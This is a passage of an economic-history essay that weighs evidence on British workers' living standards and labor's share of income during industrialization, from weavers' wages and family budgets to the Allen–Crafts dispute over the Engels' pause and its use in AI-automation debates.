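Working more is also not evidence that laborers were better off. In *Was there an 'industrious revolution' before the industrial revolution?*, Allen and Weisdorf (2010) calculated how many days a laborer had to work to buy a fixed basket of basic goods, and compared this with independent estimates of the days laborers worked. They found two periods between 1300 and 1830 when rural laborers worked more, and attributed both to hardship. Urban laborers increasingly worked more than the basket required, so they could have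 been earning extra to buy new goods.

The Economic History Society's *How many days a year did people work in England* criticizes this method for holding welfare constant throughout history. That seems a little unfair when the basket is used only for comparison with other evidence, though the criticism would apply to anyone who treated the days needed to buy it as the days worked. The same article reports Hatcher's view that it is fanciful to suppose anyone had 270 days of paid work a year before the Industrial Revolution.

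Day rates cannot show unemployment, because nobody enters a wage for a day without work. Kempster's books show how irregular building work could be. They record no work between the end of December 1700 and February 4, when a small team returned and three of the masons took a cut from 26 pence a day to 24. Two masons worked 45 of the 46 recorded weeks, while others worked as little as one. Some of the others probably found work elsewhere, but a pay book for one site can't show how many. Feinstein therefore had to make a separate allowance for unemployment, and any error in it directly affects the estimate of living standards.

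### The handloom weavers

A wage series also has to combine trades whose fortunes differed enormously. Handloom weavers are the best-known case. According to figures that Crafts takes from earlier studies, a weaver earned 75 pence a week in 1770. Then machines took over spinning, which made yarn cheap and gave weavers far more of it to weave. Their weekly pay reached 276 pence in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. But the power loom mechanized weaving too. By 1830 a handloom weaver again earned 75 pence a week, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

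Weavers' money wages fell 73 percent in the 25 years after 1805. Even if the cost of living had dropped by a quarter, they would have lost nearly two-thirds of their purchasing power. The power loom may not have been the only cause, since the huge growth in the number of weavers probably pushed down pay too. But mechanization also caused that growth, because cheap machine-spun yarn had drawn so many people into the trade.

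How much of this appears in an average wage depends on the occupational weights, the share of the workforce that the average assigns to each trade. The example below uses the weavers' actual pay in an imaginary town of 100 workers, with all wages in pence per week.

| Stage | Weavers | Weavers' pay | Other workers' pay | Average, actual numbers | Average, weavers fixed at 4% | Average, weavers fixed at 24% |
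|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 24 | 276 | 140 | 173 | 145 | 173 |
| Power looms arrive | 24 | 75 | 150 | 132 | 147 | 132 |
| Most weavers have gone | 4 | 75 | 150 | 147 | 147 | 132 |

If the weavers' weight is fixed at 4 percent, the average rises slightly and hides their losses. Historians could easily make this mistake with real data, because there were nearly as few handloom weavers in 1850 as in 1780, and weights from either date would give the trade far less importance than it had in 1820. Fixing the weight at 24 percent instead makes the average fall by nearly a quarter and never recover, even though most of the weavers have left the trade.

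An average with changing weights uses the actual number of workers in each trade, so it shows the fall and then an 11 percent recovery, even though neither weavers nor other workers get a raise. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted. The recovery is real if the 20 missing weavers found jobs at 150 pence. But if they kept weaving until they died, and young people went into other trades, the average recovers without any weaver becoming better off.

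Weavers mattered less nationally than they did in the town. If they made up 5 percent of earners nationally and began on the average wage, a 73 percent fall in their wages would lower the national average by less than 4 percent. Modest gains elsewhere could easily hide that, and there were gains elsewhere. Crafts cites Allen's estimates that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. A series limited to manual workers would miss any improvement for people who moved into the lower middle class.

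Some displaced workers left hardly any wage record. Machines replaced hand spinners, most of them women, before they replaced weavers. *Losing the thread* defends the research that produced the first long-run series of spinners' wages, and finds that their pay was low.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, gave farm laborers paid work in winter, when there was little else to do. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, an uprising of rural laborers, were a response to the spread of threshing machines. In Crafts's summary of the evidence, the machines "wiped out winter earnings for many agricultural labourers".

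A day-rate series could miss this loss. A laborer who lost 50 of his 250 days' work would lose a fifth of his income even if his day rate stayed the same. Threshing payments, which make up a large share of the 19,417 farm payments Clark collected, are no more reliable. A farm that bought a machine presumably stopped paying men to thresh by hand, so the surviving payments would come increasingly from farms that had not mechanized. The riots are good evidence that the machines hurt people, but they don't show how much income each laborer lost.

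A narrow wage series can show a loss from mechanization if it covers the pay and working time of one exposed trade before and after the machines arrived, and if there is some way to separate their effect from that of a bad harvest or a glut of workers. Ruling out a loss is much harder, because the series would have to record what workers actually received, including board, and count the days they could not find work. It would also have to cover the declining trades, with weights from when those trades were large, and follow workers after they left their trades. No series for industrializing Britain does all of this. Following workers is probably the hardest part, because they disappear from an employer's accounts when they leave the payroll.

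## What did household budgets show that wages did not?

A household budget covers a family rather than an employer's payroll, so it still counts a man who has lost his job. It lists what each member earned, what the parish gave, and often what the family spent. In the surviving budgets from industrializing Britain, a husband's pay is a poor guide to his family's income. Husbands' average real earnings rose by more than half between the early 1830s and the late 1840s, while family income hardly rose.

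The same wage also has to feed different numbers of people. Hannah and John North married in Odiham, Hampshire, in 1804 and had seven children. *Beyond the male breadwinner* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2021) calculates that their household needed 5,000 calories a day at first, 9,375 after ten years and 13,600 at its largest. Its needs grew from 2 to 5.4 "respectability" baskets, the unit Humphries and Weisdorf used for men's yearly pay. Even around 1850, an unskilled man's yearly pay bought only about 3.3 baskets. If a man's pay only kept up with prices, a real wage index would stay flat even as his household's needs more than doubled.

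What matters for a family is closer to this:

income per consumer = (husband's pay + wife's pay + children's pay + poor relief + home produce) / number of consumers

A child counts as a fraction of an adult. A wage index follows only the husband's pay.

### Davies, Eden and the 1,350 families

David Davies, the rector of Barkham in Berkshire, began collecting the accounts of farm laborers' families in 1787 and got correspondents in other parishes to do the same. Sir Frederick Eden published a wider survey, *The State of the Poor*, in 1797. Historians have often used these budgets to weight price indices. But both men were investigating poverty, so they had reason to pick struggling families, and Eden's budgets came from years when food prices were unusually high.

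*Old Questions, New Data, and Alternative Perspectives* (1992) uses the largest collection of household budgets, the accounts of 1,350 married couples. Horrell and Humphries found that men's earnings in these budgets rose, as real wage rates did, but that family incomes grew less. Their later article, *The Origins and Expansion of the Male Breadwinner Family*, describes the budgets' 59 sources, which date from 1787 to 1865 and include parliamentary papers, local archives and village autobiographies.

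The household budgets did not come from a designed sample. The households were larger than the national average, and the mix of occupations changed from one period to the next. Horrell and Humphries therefore studied each occupation separately, then weighted the results by each occupation's share of national employment. Husbands' earnings grew at about the same rate as in existing wage series, which suggests that the figures for husbands are reliable but can't confirm those for other household members.

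Their averages make it possible to estimate family income, by dividing the husband's earnings by his share of the total.

| Years | Husband's real earnings (£ a year, 1820–24 prices) | Husband's share of family income | Implied family income (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791–95 | 30.6 | 73% | 42 |
| 1816–20 | 24.3 | 66% | 37 |
| 1831–35 | 27.1 | 55% | 49 |
| 1846–50 | 42.2 | 83% | 51 |
| 1860–65 | 40.7 | 81% | 50 |

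From the early 1790s to the early 1830s, husbands' earnings fell 11 percent while implied family income rose 17 percent. Over the next fifteen years, husbands' earnings rose 56 percent but family income rose only 3 percent. A pessimist relying on men's wages would therefore understate the growth in family income in the first period, and an optimist would overstate it in the second. The family income figures are crude because they come from dividing one average by another. The budgets also come from different families each time, so some of these changes may reflect which families were surveyed. Still, the errors would have to be very large for husbands' earnings and family income to have followed the same path.

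The gap between a man's pay and his family's needs also varied by trade. *Expenditure on necessities as a proportion of men’s earnings 1781 1854* (Humphries, 2018) tabulates food and housing spending by families in six groups as a percentage of the husband's earnings. One group is outworkers, such as handloom weavers, who made goods at home for merchants.

| Husband's work | 1787–96 | 1830–40 | 1841–54 | Budgets, all periods |
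|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, high-wage counties | 98 | 156 | 100 | 45 |
| Farming, low-wage counties | 114 | 75 | 107 | 93 |
| Mining | 115 | – | 85 | 29 |
| Factory | 121 | 72 | 98 | 37 |
| Outwork | 136 | 177 | – | 37 |
| Skilled trades | 124 | 81 | 82 | 13 |

A figure above 100 means that the husband's pay did not cover food and rent, let alone coal or clothes. In the first period this was true of every group except farm workers in high-wage counties, who had almost nothing to spare. The figure for tradesmen later fell below 100 and stayed there. For miners it moved above and below 100 before reaching 85 in the last period. Outworkers' position had become much worse by the 1830s.

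A wage index could not show this, because it doesn't measure what a family needed or who else was earning. But the evidence for the tradesmen's improvement comes from 13 budgets spread over more than sixty years. The full table, which also covers 1810–17 and 1824–25, has 254 budgets in 22 combinations of occupation and period, or about a dozen each. If incomes within a trade typically differed from the average by 30 percent, an average of twelve families would have a margin of error of about 17 percent either way, even in a random sample. Samples this small can't show whether real incomes rose 12 percent or 18, the kind of difference that separates Feinstein's estimates from Allen's. They are much better evidence that a typical outworker's family could not live on his pay.

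### When more of the family works

Children usually brought in more money than their mothers. In Horrell and Humphries's budgets, wives earned at most 5 percent of family income in high-wage farming counties and 12 percent in low-wage ones, while outworkers' children earned up to a third. These shares understate the work involved, because a woman's daily wage was perhaps a third to a half of a man's. A wife who earned a tenth of her family's income could have worked far more than a tenth of its hours.

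Children's pay mattered most when a family was largest. Two surveys of Lancashire and Cheshire from 1816–17 recorded the father's age in 296 households. Fathers' earnings leveled off early and fell from about age 45, while the number of people to feed kept growing. Children supplied about a third of income in the middle years, and without their pay, income per consumer would have dropped in most occupations.

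Families also kept pigs, grew potatoes, collected firewood and gleaned the fields after harvest. Women and children probably did most of this work, and it never appears in a wage series. For the farm families that still did this work in the 1840s, the produce was worth nearly a third of the husband's earnings. Across all non-farming households, it was usually worth about 2 percent. Fewer families did such work as towns grew and landowners enclosed the commons. A family that lost its potato ground and had to buy potatoes was worse off even if its real wage stayed the same.

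Poor relief, the money parishes paid to people in need, was also small on average. It reached 8 percent of family income in low-wage farming counties between 1821 and 1840 and had almost disappeared from the budgets by mid-century. These averages understate its importance because they cover working couples, while widows and deserted wives depended on it most.

A nine-year-old's wages count as a gain in family income, which is hard to accept if she went to work because her father's pay had collapsed. The wages a miner's wife gives up count as a loss, even if she stopped hauling coal because her husband now earned enough. To judge whether extra earners made a family better off, a historian needs to know why they worked and what they gave up to do it.

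In the budgets, the share of wives with recorded work fell from 66 percent in 1787–1815 to 45 percent in 1846–65. In mining families it fell from 40 percent to zero while husbands' pay rose. Some of these wives may have been glad to stop, although the 1842 law restricting women's work underground left others no choice. In low-wage farming counties the share fell from 85 percent to 63 percent, more likely because the jobs had disappeared. Horrell and Humphries describe these as two routes to the male breadwinner family, one through higher pay and more leisure and the other through dependence and lost work.

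Horrell and Humphries also used a regression on 930 households to test what determined whether wives worked. Wives were more likely to work when they could earn more themselves, and less likely when their husbands earned more. After allowing for these effects and for the number of children, wives' employment still fell rapidly in the first half of the nineteenth century. Horrell and Humphries attribute this to changing institutions and ideas about women's work. That is plausible, but the regression measures the fall as a time trend, which captures whatever the other variables don't explain, and that could include a shortage of jobs.

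The pessimists have the better case on children. In every occupation, children started work younger after the Napoleonic Wars than before. In factory families, the average starting age fell from 9.9 to 8.3. About a quarter of the children living at home worked in each period, but more teenagers had moved out, and younger brothers and sisters took their places at work.

Those departures also distort the measure. When a sixteen-year-old left for lodgings, their wage dropped out of the family budget even though they were still earning it. Some of the fall in children's contributions is therefore a composition effect, which would look like lost earnings in a comparison of household incomes.

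### Families that lost a breadwinner

The 1,350 budgets come from couples, and the figures for husbands' contributions cover only households where the husband had work. Horrell and colleagues tried to include families without a working husband by modeling an entire marriage. In their model, the couple work full-time from age 15 to 25 and save what they can. After the wedding, the husband works full-time until old age, and the wife works one day a week while the children are young and two days a week once they are older. Their savings earn no interest, and they cannot borrow. If their earnings and savings fall short of a respectable standard of living, the model calculates how many days each child aged six or over would have to work.

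The figures for men's pay come from the yearly contracts that Humphries and Weisdorf had collected. Family sizes come from parish records covering 9,387 families of unskilled men. In 1,584 of these families, both parents survived to the end of the child-rearing years. From about 1700, an average family with both parents alive and the husband in steady work could live respectably without sending its children out to work. The largest families struggled until about 1830.

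The results are much worse for a family whose husband was at home but earned nothing. Even if the wife worked full-time, the couple's current earnings could not reach the respectable standard until the 1840s, and then only if they had no children. Families whose father had died or left did slightly better, because they no longer had to feed him and had no more children.

These situations were common. About 16 percent of working-class children lost their fathers before they were 14, and working people's memoirs suggest that a similar share had fathers who had left or could not provide. Horrell and colleagues conclude that about a third of working families lacked a reliable male earner. *Stature and relative deprivation* (Horrell, Humphries and Voth, 1998) found that poor relief only partly made up for women's low earnings in fatherless households, and that children from these homes were overrepresented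 among child workers in mines and factories.

The model probably makes intact families look too comfortable. It assumes that everyone who wanted work at the going wage could find it, and its young couples in the 1780s save £101 by the time they marry, whereas other evidence suggests that two servants might have saved £27 to £60. A companion article, *Family standards of living over the long run, England 1280-1850* (Weisdorf, Humphries and Horrell, 2021), stresses that men's work alone rarely kept a family at a respectable level over these centuries. That conclusion is closer to what the budgets of the 1780s and 1790s suggest.

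Men's wages can't explain why child labor and poor relief both expanded when wages were supposedly rising, but the model helps explain it. Horrell and colleagues estimate that struggling families of these kinds needed about £2.4 million in relief in 1801, compared with the £4 million that England and Wales spent on all claimants. The match is encouraging but loose, because most of the £2.4 million comes from assuming that children in these families found only half the work they needed.

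### Feinstein's path from earnings to living standards

Feinstein approached the family from the other direction. He started with the average real earnings of men and women in manual work and then adjusted them for the things a family would notice. In simplified form:

family living standard = (real earnings × share of the year in work) / (consumers per earner × relative cost of town life)

Real wages rose by less than 30 percent by the 1850s, but after the adjustments, the gain for an average working-class family was less than 15 percent. If both figures are near their limits, the adjustments lower the estimated living standard of the 1850s by about 12 percent, which halves the gain.

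Other evidence gives a rough idea of how much each step contributed, which the two totals do not show. Dependants probably contributed most. The parish records show that births in an average unskilled family rose by about one between 1760 and 1820. A couple with three children at home needs 3.5 baskets, counting each child as half. If half of the extra children survived infancy, the average need rises to 3.75, lowering the family's standard of living by about 7 percent. This estimate applies only to the years when the house was fullest, and to slightly different dates, so it is more likely to overstate the effect than understate it.

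On that estimate, unemployment and town life together account for roughly 5 percent. Unemployment affects the comparison only if it changed. A rate of 8 percent in both the 1780s and the 1850s would make families poorer in both decades without changing the growth rate, but a rise from 5 percent to 10 would account for the whole 5 percent. Town life would also account for all of it if another quarter of families moved to places where high rents, dirt and disease were equivalent to a one-fifth increase in the cost of living. Rents can be measured, but pricing dirt and disease requires a judgment about what people would have paid to avoid them.

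The couples' budgets offer a partial check on Feinstein's adjustment. Between 1791–95 and 1860–65, husbands' real earnings rose 33 percent and implied family income 20 percent, so here too family income grew considerably less than the husband's earnings. This agreement is weaker than it looks because Horrell and Humphries used an earlier version of Feinstein's cost-of-living index, and because the gap in their figures comes from wives and children earning less, which is only part of what Feinstein was adjusting for.

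### Consumption, heights and mortality

Consumption per head is the most direct evidence on living standards that needs neither a wage nor a price index, and it mostly favors the pessimists. Sugar consumption was a little under 20 pounds a head in the first decade of the 1800s and again in the 1840s, which fits Mokyr's doubts that wages grew fast. In 1995 Clark, Michael Huberman and Lindert, two of whom were leading optimists, called the same problem a "food puzzle", because food supplies per head barely grew between 1770 and 1850 although their income estimates implied that people should have been buying much more. People doing lighter indoor work may have needed less food, so flat consumption does not prove flat incomes, but it is hard to reconcile with a doubling of incomes.

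Adult height reflects food, illness and work during childhood. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found from military recruits' records that men born in the 1820s were taller than those born in the mid-eighteenth century, and that heights then fell. John Komlos analyzed much of the same material and found a decline in the late eighteenth century. They disagreed largely because the army turned away short men and kept changing the minimum height, so historians have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records.

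A more basic objection is that recruits choose to enlist. Suppose that laborers average 65 inches and craftsmen 67, and that the army recruits equal numbers of each, so the average recruit is 66 inches tall. Then craftsmen's pay rises and most of them stop enlisting. If nine recruits in ten are now laborers, the average falls to 65.2 inches, though nobody has become shorter. Prison and convict records have a similar problem because the labor market also affects who ends up in them. Height data are more convincing for comparing children in the same set of records than for dating a national decline.

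Death records cover nearly everyone, which makes mortality the strongest of these checks. Life expectancy at birth in England stayed around 40 from the 1820s to the 1850s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that in the large provincial towns it fell from about 35 in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. Wages were higher in those towns than in the villages their workers came from. Some of the difference was probably compensation for living there, and a national wage average counts that compensation as a gain.

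## Did labor's share of income fall in industrializing Britain?

Family budgets and death rates show how workers lived, but not how Britain divided its income between workers and the owners of land and capital. In the best-known estimate, from Allen's *Engels' pause*, labor's share fell from 55.8 percent around 1800 to 44.4 percent around 1860. In 2020, Crafts started from the same money wages but found that labor's share rose slightly. Most of the other evidence is closer to Crafts's finding, though it doesn't rule out a temporary fall.

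### How Allen measured the shares

Allen estimated landowners' income by multiplying real rent per acre by the area of farmland. He counted what was left of real GDP after wages and rent as profit, which includes the return on housing and the net income of family businesses after deducting a salary for the owner's work. Because profit is calculated as the remainder, any error in GDP or the wage bill also changes profit.

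Most of the fall in labor's share came early. In the ten-year averages that Crafts tabulates from Allen's data, it was down to 48.3 percent by 1820. Landowners' share also fell, from 18.3 percent in 1800 to 8.5 percent in 1860, while the share going to profits rose from 25.9 percent to 47.1 percent. The profit rate, which is profits divided by the capital stock, rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth.

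Business records partly support these profit rates. Knick Harley found net returns of 9 to 13 percent in the cotton industry around 1800. Pat Hudson found that wool and worsted firms earned 12 to 16 percent on their business capital in the 1850s. About half of that capital was trade credit, so Allen infers that the firms earned over 20 percent on buildings and machines. But textiles changed more than any other part of the economy, so their profits are weak evidence for the country as a whole.

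### Why Allen thought the pause began and ended

Some historians had attributed slow wage growth to accidental factors, such as wartime harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen set these factors aside because a fairly simple growth model could reproduce the same trends without them. He also rejected the idea that surplus farm labor held wages down, since only 36 percent of the workforce was in farming by 1801.

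In the model, output depends on labor, capital and land, and technology multiplies labor:

output = f(*A* × labor, capital, land)

If *A* doubles, each worker does the work of two, so the economy has twice as many "effective workers". Workers in the model save nothing, which fits the household budgets, so all investment comes out of profits and rents. Allen estimated from data for 1770 to 1913 that capitalists saved more of their income than landowners did:

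investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the mix of capital and labor changes when their relative cost changes. Under Allen's parameters, it was about 0.2 in 1810, a very low value. He considered this realistic because most trades had few ways to replace workers with equipment, and because every new job in a growing town required housing and roads. At 0.2, a 1 percent fall in capital per effective worker raises the return on capital by about 5 percent relative to pay per effective worker, so total profits rise by about 4 percent relative to total wages.

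In the model, the pause begins when growth in technology, *A*, speeds up from 0.4 percent a year before 1801 to 1.3 percent a year over the next three decades. Capital grew more slowly than the number of effective workers, so it became scarce and its owners took a larger share of income. But those owners also saved, and with Allen's shares the investment formula has investment rising from 7.6 percent of GDP in 1800 to 9.3 percent in 1840. By the middle of the century capital was growing as fast as effective labor, and wages could rise along with output. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

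When Allen reran the model with productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and no change in inequality. When he removed population growth instead, wages followed output with little delay and the shares hardly moved. Population growth made the shortage of capital worse because the added workers needed equipment. But population growth could not have caused the pause alone, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising in line with productivity.

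Allen's model coherently explains how a pause could happen, but it isn't independent evidence that labor's share fell, because he chose the parameters so that labor received 68 percent of income in 1770 and 58 percent in 1860. He presents the timing of the changes between those dates as a test, and the model does well on it. The 68 percent is also hard to justify, since Allen's own series has 56.5 percent for 1770 and the other estimates for around that date are between 58 and 61 percent.

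The estimate of the elasticity also depends on the assumed fall in labor's share. Allen says the change in shares between 1770 and 1860 implies the parameters that make capital and technology so dependent on each other. If labor's share barely changed, the case for an elasticity as low as 0.2 is weaker, and so is the explanation of the pause.

In *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, an early version of the article, Allen (2005) notes that the model is also limited because its economy produces only one good. Workers in it cannot make cheap cloth and buy expensive bread, so the real consumption wage is the same as the real product wage.

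### What Crafts changed

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published annual estimates of Britain's nominal and real GDP, along with a GDP deflator, which Allen did not have in 2009. Crafts used the deflator to convert Feinstein's money wages into a product wage, the wage measure that determines the labor share. Crafts states the same conclusion in his summary of the version of the article published in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022.

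The calculation takes labor's share in a base year, multiplies it by the growth in real wages and divides by the growth in output per worker. Crafts set the share at 55.8 percent in 1800, which is Allen's own figure. These are the other numbers for 1840, with 1770 as 100:

| | 1800 | 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 113.8 | 143.9 | 26% |
| Real product wage | 104.2 | 139.8 | 34% |
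| Real consumption wage | 109.3 | 127.1 | 16% |

With the product wage, labor's share rises:

55.8 × (139.8 / 104.2) / (143.9 / 113.8) = 59.2 percent

With the consumption wage, it appears to fall:

55.8 × (127.1 / 109.3) / (143.9 / 113.8) = 51.3 percent

Both lines use the same money wages and output. The results differ by nearly 8 percentage points because the cost of living rose 15 percent relative to the price of British output. A large part of that output was cotton cloth and other manufactures for export, which became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Britain's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840.

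Cloth became cheaper, so much of the gain from higher output went to customers, many of them abroad, as on the imaginary island that exported cloth and lived on bread. Comparing output per worker with wages adjusted for the cost of bread and rent makes it look as if the mill owners kept that gain.

The choice of deflator explains most of the disagreement about labor's share in 1840, which Allen puts at 49.0 percent, but less of the disagreement about 1860. Even with the consumption wage, labor's share in 1860 is 54.8 percent in Crafts's data, almost as high as in 1800 and over 10 points higher than Allen found. Much of that difference comes from output. Output per worker rose about 69 percent from 1800 to 1860 by Allen's growth rates, but 44 percent in the newer data. With the newer output figures, most of the long decline in labor's share disappears, whichever wage is used. The consumption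 wage still produces a dip around 1840, but it is over by 1850.

Crafts does find a large increase in profits, from 17.2 percent of income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860. But land rents fell from 21.8 percent to 8.5, and labor's share barely changed, from 61.0 percent to 60.2. In Crafts's phrase, income moved "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". These shares also cast doubt on Allen's account of how Britain financed its investment. With Crafts's figures for 1840, Allen's formula gives investment of 7.3 percent of GDP, slightly less than in 1800. Actual investment in the 1830s and 1840s was about 11 percent. Allen fitted the formula to his own shares, so this is not quite a fair test. But if profits grew as little as Crafts thinks, owners must have begun to save a larger fraction of their income for some reason outside the model.

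The new estimates fluctuate more than the conclusion suggests. Labor's share falls from 61.0 percent in 1770 to 56.8 in 1780, and it jumps from 59.2 in 1840 to 65.3 in 1850 before dropping back. Some of this is probably noise, since Crafts appears to combine five-year average wages with single-year output. The 1860 figure also looks wrong, because the wages and output in the 2020 paper imply 62.1 percent rather than the reported 60.2. The difference is small, and correcting it would help Crafts's argument.

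The change in labor's share also depends on the starting date. The share rises by 3.4 percentage points from 1800 to 1840 but falls by 1.8 points from 1770 to 1840. Crafts suggests that the term "Engels' pause", if it still applies at all, fits the late eighteenth century, when labor's share fell before recovering. That would date the pause to before Britain installed most of its steam engines and nearly all of its power looms.

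### Testing the two estimates

Other estimates of labor's share are mostly higher than Allen's after 1800. Crafts compiled the figures in this table, which are in percent. Some come from social tables, in which contemporaries listed the classes of society with the number of families and average income in each. Allen analyzed the social tables in 2019, ten years after publishing *Engels' pause*.

| Year | Allen, *Engels' pause* | Crafts | Clark | Social tables |
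|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 59.1 (1759) |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 56.6 (1798) |
| 1820 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 60.9 | – |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 56.6 (1846) |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 55.1 (1867) |

The best check on Allen's series comes from the end of the period, when the records are better. R. C. O. Matthews, Feinstein and J. C. Odling-Smee estimated that labor received 57.8 percent of national income in 1856: 43.5 percent as wages, 6.9 percent as salaries and 7.4 percent as the labor income of the self-employed. Allen's series is supposed to cover all three, but its figure for 1860 is hardly more than manual wages alone, so the series seems very likely to be too low by then.

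The social tables suggest that labor's share in 1800 was not much higher than the figure of about 58 percent for the 1850s, which is evidence against a lasting fall. Allen's later work, based on them, gives labor exactly the same share in 1798 and 1846. The tables cover single years and come from different observers, so they can't rule out a dip and recovery between those dates. But they contradict *Engels' pause*, which puts labor's share below 50 percent in 1846.

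Clark's estimates are the most favorable to workers. Clark added up wages, rents and returns on capital, and found that labor's share rose by more than 7 percentage points between 1800 and 1860. Part of the rise comes from Clark's own estimates of money wages, which Crafts did not use. Allen objected to Clark's method of estimating total income, which missed some income in the middle of the century, mostly from running businesses. Clark scaled up the earlier totals by the same proportion. This put national income in 1801 well above the £232 million that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated. If Clark's total is too high, the estimate of labor's share in 1801 is too low and its later rise is exaggerated.

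Allen's strongest evidence is his check in money values, which needs no price index. He took Deane and Cole's national income in money, replaced their wage figures with Feinstein's, and found that labor's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. He concluded that the shift was "not simply due to relative price movements". Crafts's criticism of the consumption wage does not affect this result. Allen and Crafts also disagree about the size of the economy in pounds. Both used Feinstein's money wages, and presumably similar numbers of workers, so total money income must have grown about 18 percent more in Allen's calculation than in Crafts's over those forty years.

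Whether labor's share fell depends heavily on how far the income tax returns understated property income in 1801. Clark thought evasion was worse than Deane and Cole had allowed for. If so, they set national income too low in 1801 and labor's share too high, which would make the share appear to fall afterwards. Allen replied that three contemporaries had put national income at between £204 million and £243 million, close to Deane and Cole's figure. That is reasonable support, but the new income tax had prompted those estimates too, so they may share its errors. Allen's money figures also seem to put labor's share too low in 1841. They give 45 percent, which would require a rise of nearly 13 points by 1856.

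Both Allen and Crafts also assume that everyone's pay moved in line with the pay of manual workers. Allen raised manual earnings by a constant 14 percent to allow for clerks, shopkeepers, professionals and others whose work paid better. But in his appendix he derives 12 percent, by assuming that these people made up 16 percent of the workforce and earned 1.75 times as much as manual workers. As a check, he compared the number of better-paid workers this implied for 1801, 759,000, with the 786,000 suggested by a social table.

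That supports the assumption for 1801 but not for later years. The lower middle class nearly doubled as a share of families between 1798 and 1846. If its growth raised the better-paid group from 16 to 23 percent of the workforce, average earnings would have risen almost 5 percent more than manual earnings did. Labor's share in 1840 would then be about 62 percent using Crafts's figures and 51 percent using Allen's. Some of these families probably lived partly on the return from a shop or workshop, so the correction is likely smaller, but it would still make a fall in labor's share less likely.

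Humphries and Weisdorf set labor's share at 60 percent in 1800. With that base, Crafts's method gives 63.7 percent in 1840 instead of 59.2, but the direction of change is the same. Because profits are what remains after wages and rents, a higher base for labor makes the initial profit share smaller and its later growth sharper.

The rent figures affect only the division between landowners and capitalists. They depend on a series in Clark's *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (2002), which measures what land would fetch in a competitive market. Many tenants on customary leases paid less, so some of the income that Allen and Crafts assign to landowners in 1770 belonged to farmers, and the later shift from rent to profit was smaller than it appears. Allen says that several rent series agree reasonably well, so the correction is probably modest.

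Crafts's output data are a larger source of uncertainty. Clark argues in *Growth or stagnation?* that Broadberry and colleagues greatly overstate the growth of English farm output between 1200 and 1800, though other historians disagree. If Clark is right about the last decades before 1800, output per worker grew more slowly in those decades than Crafts's data show, and the fall in labor's share that Crafts finds there would shrink or disappear. The criticism matters less for the years after 1800, which are the most important for *Engels' pause*.

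Together, the estimates make a large, lasting fall in labor's share after 1800 unlikely, but they don't establish that the share rose. Most are consistent with a temporary fall of a few percentage points sometime between 1770 and 1840, though the data are too rough to date such a fall.

### How 46 and 12 percent traveled

Most people who cite Engels' pause give two growth rates for 1780 to 1840, 46 percent for output per worker and 12 percent for real wages, and do not mention a labor share. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey used these figures in *The Technology Trap* (2019), a history of automation in which he treats industrial Britain as a warning about AI. According to Crafts, Frey describes stagnant wages, surging profits and a falling labor share.

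Crafts checked both numbers against Allen's own data and found that neither matched. Allen's wage series gives 18 percent rather than 12, and the 46 percent seems to be a mistake, because Allen's method, applied to the sources he names, gives 39 percent. With these corrections, which require no new evidence, output per worker grew about twice as fast as real wages, rather than nearly four times as fast.

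If real wages grew 12 percent and output per worker grew 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, the ratio of real wages to output per worker fell 23 percent. If they grew 18 and 39 percent, it fell 15 percent. With Crafts's product wage and the newer output data, the ratio rose 4 percent, and only this last ratio measures the labor share.

The old figures of 46 and 12 percent are still in use. Machajewski (2026) repeated them in *The Digital Engels' Pause*, a newsletter about AI and pay, and wrote that the gains had gone almost entirely to the owners of capital.

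Crafts's figures have also been quoted selectively. ITIF (2020), a commentary from a US technology policy think tank, used them against people who doubt that new technology will help ordinary workers. It pointed out that wages rose 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, not far behind the 16 percent rise in output per worker. Crafts highlights the same years, but stopping at 1820 makes the gap look small. By 1840, real consumption wages were up 27 percent since 1770 and output per worker was up 44 percent.

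*The jobs apocalypse*, a press article skeptical of mass unemployment from AI, quotes Crafts's remark that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template". A few lines earlier, it describes the early 1800s as the middle of Engels' pause. Crafts's estimates show labor's share rising by then, so the article relies on both sides of the dispute. Crafts was also writing about how income was divided, not how many people had jobs.

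### Is Britain a precedent for rapid automation?

Crafts also argues that Britain before 1830 is a poor guide to an economy in which machines take over work quickly. Output per worker grew less than 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770, so no such rapid change was happening across the economy as a whole. This argument would hold even if the labor share estimates were wrong.

Steam power best illustrates how slowly the inventions raised productivity. It added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth installing in most places, and Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam capacity in 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers. Most people worked in farming,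 services or trades that the inventions had barely reached.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also finds slow growth. It estimates that productivity in England grew 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 percent per decade, or about half a percent a year, between 1810 and 1860.

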